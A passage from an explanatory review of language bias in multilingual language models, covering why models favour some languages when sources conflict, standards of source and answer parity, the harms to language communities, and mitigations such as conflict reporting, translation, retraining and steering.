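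This would explain why Chinese avoids the disadvantage despite its script, since names in the Chinese text stay in Latin letters. It would also explain why Russian recovered when the question was in Russian, and why Russian does no worse than other languages in tests that do not depend on names.

The single-language check provides further evidence. The next table adds up its results for four small models that often missed names in Russian text: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-NeMo, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-4B. It leaves out Yi-1.5-9B, which found almost no names in Russian text even when the question was in Russian.

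| Language of the text | Names found, question in the same language | Names found, question in another language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 38 of 48 (79%) | 165 of 192 (86%) |
| German | 39 of 48 (81%) | 140 of 192 (73%) |
| Russian | 39 of 48 (81%) | 91 of 192 (47%) |

These models found names in Russian text when asked in Russian as often as they found names in German text when asked in German. They had trouble with Russian text mainly when the question was in another language, which is what a difference in spelling would cause. This explanation does not fit one result with Chinese questions, where GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-4B found 22 of the 24 names in Russian text, although the names in those questions were probably in Latin letters too.

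There is also good reason to doubt that the Russian names are in Cyrillic. Chinese writers normally convert foreign names into Chinese characters, but the experiment's Chinese sentences kept even "John" in Latin letters. The researchers filled in the names automatically, so they may have put the Latin spellings into the Russian sentences too. If so, spelling cannot explain the bias, and the poor result for Russian remains unexplained.

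Cyrillic names could also have affected the scoring, but this cannot explain most of the bias. If a model misspelled a Russian name when converting it into Latin letters, the answer would count as a retrieval failure, and Russian would lose a possible win. But in the shortest bilingual haystacks, GPT-5-mini always gave at least one valid name, and Russian still lost 316 of its 348 decisive pairs.

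Another possible explanation, that models have learned to associate Russian-language text with disinformation, seems unlikely. The invented facts concern singers, editors and company bosses, and appear in articles translated from English-language news. The bias also mostly didn't affect citations or persist when the question was in Russian, as it should have if models distrusted Russian sources.

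### English inside the network

A model might favour English because it processes text partly in English internally, whatever language it reads. Wang and colleagues saw such processing when they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for Canada's capital. If this is common, an English statement would need less conversion and might influence the answer more.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied where mixed-language questions lie between their single-language versions in a model's internal states. An English sentence might contain the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, or a Korean sentence might contain the English title. At each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors for the words of the question and calculated

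anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other version

A positive value means the mixed question is closer to the English version. They also corrected for the fact that even unrelated sentences can have very similar vectors in some models.

Across ten models and nine non-English languages, the average anchor bias was +0.246 with English grammar and −0.320 with the other language's grammar. The models answered from stored knowledge, and the scores measure how many words their answers shared with the reference answers.

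| Question | Average answer score |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely English | 14.8 |
| English grammar, some words from the other language | 11.3 |
| The other language's grammar, some English words | 8.7 |
| Entirely in the other language | 6.7 |

Questions with English grammar usually contain more English words, but the difference in anchor bias remained when Park and colleagues compared only questions with a balanced mixture. It also remained when they replaced English with Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese, so the internal states do not always move towards English. When they changed the word order but kept the same words, the language of the words determined whether the bias was positive or negative, and the grammar changed only its size.

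They also report that mixed questions with a higher anchor bias tended to lose less accuracy (a correlation of 0.485). The correlation is weak evidence that the bias causes the difference, because it combines ten models' results for two kinds of question that differ in both measures. An intervention gives stronger evidence, because the models' answers improved when the researchers shifted the vectors for the non-English words, in the last 30% of layers, towards the average of the English words in the same question. A question's position in the internal space can therefore affect the answer.

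The experiment contained no documents, and its main effect was to pull a question towards one of its own languages, so it doesn't show that an English document beats a Chinese one for the same reason. The effect could contribute to own-language preference if a Chinese question made Chinese text easier for the model to use. But neither Ki and colleagues' comparison of internal vectors nor the layer analysis in *Linguistic Nepotism* gives much evidence that this happens in citations.

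A general preference for English also doesn't explain why GPT-5-nano often rejects English while GPT-5.2 nearly always chooses it. Östling and Kurfalı suspect that developers largely neglect conflicting information when they train models to answer questions. If so, models might develop preferences by accident, and these could differ even between models from the same company.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

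Neither the amount of training text nor script can explain the swap results alone. Slightly weaker comprehension, name matching and internal processing that leans towards English all remain possible explanations, and different models may favour a language for different reasons.

The spelling of names would be the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could run the swap experiment twice for Russian, once with names in Cyrillic and once in Latin letters, and do the same for Chinese with Chinese characters and Latin letters. If spelling is the cause, Russian should do much better with Latin names when the question is in English, and Chinese should do worse with names in characters. If spelling makes no difference, the bias against Russian would need another explanation.

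To tell whether a model prefers English or just understands Russian less well, researchers would need a harder reading test than finding one name. They could add errors to the English articles until the model understood them only as well as the Russian ones, then rerun the tests in which the two conflict. If the model still favored the English articles, comprehension could not explain the preference. Researchers could also measure the size of the bias by counting how many times the Russian statement must be repeated to offset one English statement.

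Kurfalı plans to use activation patching to find where in the network the choice occurs. In this method, researchers copy internal states from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. They could replace the states for a Russian statement with those for its English translation, one layer at a time. If only replacements in early layers changed the answer, the model would probably be encoding the Russian statement less effectively. If replacements in late layers were enough to change it, the bias against the Russian name would more likely arise when the model selects its answer.

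## What fairness between language communities would require

A language bias can be unfair to the people who publish in a language or to the people who ask questions in it. These two problems need separate standards because completely fixing one can leave the other unchanged.

### Source parity and answer parity

Under source parity, a model is equally likely to adopt equivalent information in any language. Östling and Kurfalı's swap experiment tests this. If two equally good sources give versions A and B of a fact, exchanging their languages should not change how often the model answers A:

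P(A | A in Chinese, B in English) = P(A | A in English, B in Chinese)

Under answer parity, users get the same facts whatever language they ask in. The Waldo benchmark by Ki and colleagues tests this by keeping the articles the same and changing only the language of the question:

P(A | question in Chinese) = P(A | question in English)

Suppose Chinese and English sources are equally reliable but disagree about 100 facts. A model answers one question about each fact in Chinese and one in English, so it gives 200 answers.

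| What the model does | Answers with the English version | Answers with the Chinese version | Facts on which both groups of users get the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows English | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the question language | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reports both versions | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The model that always follows English meets answer parity but never reports the Chinese version. The model that follows the question language gives each version equally often, so it meets source parity on average, but Chinese and English speakers never get the same answer. A model that reports both versions meets both standards.

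Following the question language produces equal totals only if the numbers of questions are equal. If 180 of the 200 questions were in English, 180 answers would give the English version and 20 the Chinese one. Even with equal totals, no English speaker would ever get the Chinese version. A stricter form of source parity, which has to hold for each question language separately, would rule this out. If c is the pull towards Chinese over English and q is the pull towards the question language, it requires

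c + q = 0 for Chinese questions

c − q = 0 for English questions

and both can hold only if c and q are zero. The documents would then have the same influence on every user's answer, although stored knowledge could still make the answers differ.

Real models are less extreme. GPT-5.2 strongly favoured English in the swap experiment, but only in the roughly half of pairs where language determined the outcome. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the question language in Waldo.

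A model can meet both standards without being accurate. A model that always repeated the first document it read would meet them, as long as document order was unrelated to language. A model that always identified the more reliable source would also meet them, and it would have less need to mention the other version. Ki and colleagues want models to report a conflict when the available evidence cannot settle it.

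### Who is harmed

When a model fails source parity, some communities lose influence over what other people learn, even about those communities. Sharma and colleagues call this cultural dominance. Suppose that Bengali newspapers and an English-language news agency give different death tolls for a flood in Bangladesh. A model that always favors English sources would give everyone the agency's figure, including people who ask in Bengali. If the Bengali figure were more accurate, English speakers would be worse informed too.

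When a model fails answer parity, each language community gets a different answer, which Sharma and colleagues call an information cocoon. If the documents for each side of their fictional war were in that side's language, a model that favoured documents in the language of the question would tell each population that its own side was right. Ki and colleagues list greater polarisation and a loss of trust in multilingual systems among the possible consequences.

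Both papers tested models, not readers, so they do not show how large these harms are. People who read news in only one language already tend to hear one side. But a multilingual model may have documents from both sides in its context, leave one side out of its answer, and give no sign that it has done so. Users could find out by asking again in other languages, but Sharma and colleagues consider that too much work to expect of them.

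A predictable bias also creates an opportunity for disinformation. Östling and Kurfalı warn that people who spread false claims could choose a language that makes models more likely to repeat them. A model that met the strict form of source parity would not give them this advantage.

### Worse answers without a conflict

Speakers of one language can also get worse answers when the sources do not disagree. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voters' questions about ten US states to six models with web search in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. The models gave 900 answers in English and 900 in Spanish. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it was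 64% in English and 40% in Spanish.

Omissions account for about 64% of the overall drop. The Spanish answers often got the main point right but left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. They were no shorter than the English answers, and the models cited a similar mix of sources in both languages. Outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

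Spanish speakers got fewer of the facts they needed, which breaks answer parity in a loose sense. But handling conflicting sources better would not add a deadline that the answer left out. These questions have correct answers, and models should give them in both languages. Parity alone is not enough, since a model could achieve it by making its English answers equally incomplete.

De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to omission rather than a lack of knowledge. But a model that omits information may not have had it. Fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without citations were complete, so some of the gap may arise because a model did not search. The gap almost disappeared when the questions contained false or misleading claims about elections, which the models refuted in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones.

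### Whether language is evidence

*MLAIRE* argues for unequal treatment of languages in search results because readers can check sources in their own language. This is a good reason to show a Korean reader a Korean article, but the article is no more likely to be right because the reader understands it. If an English article disagrees, a model can cite the Korean article for one version and translate the relevant sentence of the English article for the other.

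A better argument is that local sources may know more. Suppose that local reporters get an event right 90% of the time and distant ones 70%. Suppose also that local reporters write 80% of the Korean-language reports about events in Seoul, but only 20% of the English-language ones. The chance that a report is right is then

Korean: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%

English: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%

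If a Korean and an English report contradict each other, exactly one of them is right, and the model knows nothing else about them, the odds in favour of the Korean one are

(0.86 / 0.14) / (0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 2.2

which is a probability of 68%. Language is therefore real evidence in this case. But it is evidence only about who wrote the report. If the model learns that local reporters wrote both, each has a 90% chance of being right, and the odds return to 1. If a correspondent in Seoul wrote the English report and someone abroad wrote the Korean one, the probability that the Korean report is right falls to about 21%.

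The argument also cannot justify a fixed preference for any language, since the same reasoning would favour English for an event in London. It doesn't support favouring the language of the question either, because that depends on the user, not the event. A model that used language sensibly would change its preference with the subject of the question and drop it once the source was known.

A text's language can also be a clue to state control of the press. But at least three quarters of the Chinese web documents that Waight and colleagues checked did not match state media, even among those about political leaders or institutions. A penalty on Chinese text would therefore mostly affect writers outside state media, including some in places such as Taiwan, where the Chinese government does not control the press.

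A penalty on text in a particular language would also miss much state media. MediaConnect's *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media* (2025) describes an ISD investigation in which four chatbots answered questions about the invasion of Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The Russian state broadcaster RT publishes in Spanish, while Meduza, an independent news outlet based in Latvia, publishes in Russian. A model that distrusted Russian text would discount Meduza's reporting but not RT's Spanish articles.

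Identifying a document's source is better than judging the document by its language, but it can be difficult. Waight and colleagues compared the wording of documents with known state articles, and most of the Chinese documents that matched were on websites that a list of state outlets would miss. Comparing wording would catch some of these without penalising everyone who writes in Chinese.

The biases in the swap experiment do not look like a sensible use of such clues. Many models favoured Chinese over English, and the disputed facts were about invented bands and companies, so no country's press had special knowledge of them.

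### Asking for disagreements to be reported

Changes to search, such as the reranker that Wang and colleagues trained, can bring text in more languages into a model's context, but the model still has to use it. When the texts disagree, a model that reports the disagreement would serve both standards and let each community know that another version exists.

The simplest way to get such reports is to ask for them. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that asked for more balanced answers. They used 100 English questions that web pages answer in conflicting ways, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each answer into single claims and measured the share that at least one document supported and another contradicted. A claim that acknowledges both sides can escape this count, because a document that supports only part of a claim still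 counts as supporting it, so a lower share is better.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Balanced prompt | Stronger balanced prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the balanced prompts improve awareness of conflicts, but no score improved by as much as 2 percentage points, and one got worse. The measure may miss some improvement, because an answer that gives each side its own sentence can become two claims, each contradicted by some documents. Still, the results give little reason to expect much from a general request for balance.

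The answer format may matter more. In the swap experiment, GPT-5.2 gave both names far more often when it was not told to answer with only a name. A product that requires one short answer may therefore suppress reports that the model would otherwise give.

Another option is to search for contradictions in a separate step. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues' method recognised 90% of the conflicting cases in their English test set and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the others. They also found that giving models the method's results made their answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The method could also compare documents in different languages before the model writes its answer, though its accuracy across languages would need testing.

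A useful report would name the sources, not just their languages. For Arm China, the report could read, "Arm says that Phua and Tang are in charge, but the joint venture says that Wu is." Writing only that English and Chinese sources disagree would make a dispute between two companies look like one between two language communities. A fair report also need not give both versions equal weight when one source is clearly more reliable.

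### Translating every source into one language

If all the documents are translated into one language, the model has less opportunity to favour any of them because of its language. In the algebra above, c and q both drop out. Translation could therefore serve both source parity and answer parity, though the model might still give one version and leave out the other.

In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) searched Wikipedia in many languages and translated the top five passages into English with Google Translate. Models then answered in the language of the question. Translating the passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across three sets of questions, compared with leaving them in their original languages. The gain was 2.5 points for high-resource languages and 3.7 for low-resource ones.

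Llama-3-8B gained 2.9 points on average and Command-R 2.2, but the figures for Command-R are inconsistent. Its published gains were 3.4 points for high-resource languages and 5.0 for low-resource ones, so the average over both groups cannot be below 3.4.

Higher accuracy does not show that the models became less biased, because translation may only have made the passages easier to understand. To measure the effect on bias, researchers could repeat the swap experiment with every article translated into English before the model reads it. If translation removes the bias, the model should choose the name originally in Chinese about as often as the one originally in English.

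The choice of common language also matters. When it is English, only sources in other languages contain translation errors, which could put them at a new disadvantage and undermine source parity. Models' preference for machine-translated text might counteract this. Park and Lee instead translate documents into the language of the question, and report that this reduces language preference in the answers. It also lets users read everything the model used. But which sources contain translation errors then depends on the question language, so a bad translator could cause the model to favour a different version for each group of users, which would undermine answer parity.

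### Training models to weigh sources

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models on conflicting claims from invented sources, all in English. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating a social media user's claim was enough to reverse a preference for the government's version, even though the repetition added no evidence. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

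The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer in the same way whether or not a claim was repeated. An untouched copy of the model served as the teacher, and training minimised

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two models' answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a claim is repeated.

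In conflicts between a government source and a claim with no source, combining the training with a prompt about credibility reduced the shift in the model's preference caused by repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, or by 79%. The model kept most of its preference for the government source when nothing was repeated, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

This method serves source parity only indirectly. English makes up about half of the web, so the English version of a disputed fact may often appear on more pages, and a model that counts copies as evidence would favour it. Researchers could also apply the method to language directly, by recording a model's answers when both statements are in the same language, then training it to give the same answers when one is translated. Schuster and colleagues did not try this.

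However, their training preserves the preferences a model already has, including the one for governments, rather than teaching it which sources deserve trust. Where the state controls the press, this could lead the model to favour an official account over that of a witness who contradicts it. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be captured, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutions that speak about them. Asking a model about its preferences is also a poor way to check them. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when the two conflicted.

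Ki and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of the question language. They switched off the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) associated with it, and they trained a small set of added parameters. Training worked better, reducing the difference between question languages by up to 61.5%. At that rate, a difference of 60 points would shrink to about 23.

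Retraining a model to answer consistently across languages supports answer parity. But a model that always followed the English source would also give the same answer in every question language, so researchers need to check which source a retrained model follows as well as how consistent it is.

### Steering a model's internal states

Researchers can also change a model's answers while it runs, without retraining it. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The model received no documents, so the experiment concerns stored knowledge and answer parity, not source parity.

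Many of the differences involved facts with several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Manev collected pairs of answers, one that the model preferred in English and one that it preferred in the other language. From the internal states that each kind of answer produced, he calculated a direction v, and then added it to the model's state h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

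where α sets the strength of the change. For comparison, he also simply told the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the corresponding language community. The table shows the distance between the answers to English questions and the answers in the target language, for the version of the test with the clearest results. Zero means that the model gave the same answers equally often, and 1 means that the answers had nothing in common.

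| Target language | No change | Perspective prompt | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 |

The prompt did better than steering in all three languages, but neither removed even a quarter of the distance in any of them, and the Spanish results were not statistically significant. Steering also damaged answers that had needed no correction, while the prompt barely affected them. In one set-up, the Bulgarian version of steering made the model's answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36.

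The prompt had a much broader effect on cultural questions. Manev wrote English multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with an option typical of the target culture. The model chose that option 33% of the time without the prompt and 86% with it. With steering, the figure stayed at 33%. The prompt therefore seems to make the model adopt another community's outlook in general, which is more than an English speaker asking about someone's nationality would want.

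Making a model's English answers more like its Bulgarian ones does not bring them closer to its German ones. Giving the same answers in many languages would require a single target for all of them, and choosing one community's answers as the target would favour that community. If a question asks for the citizenship of someone who has two, the model could avoid the choice by naming both.
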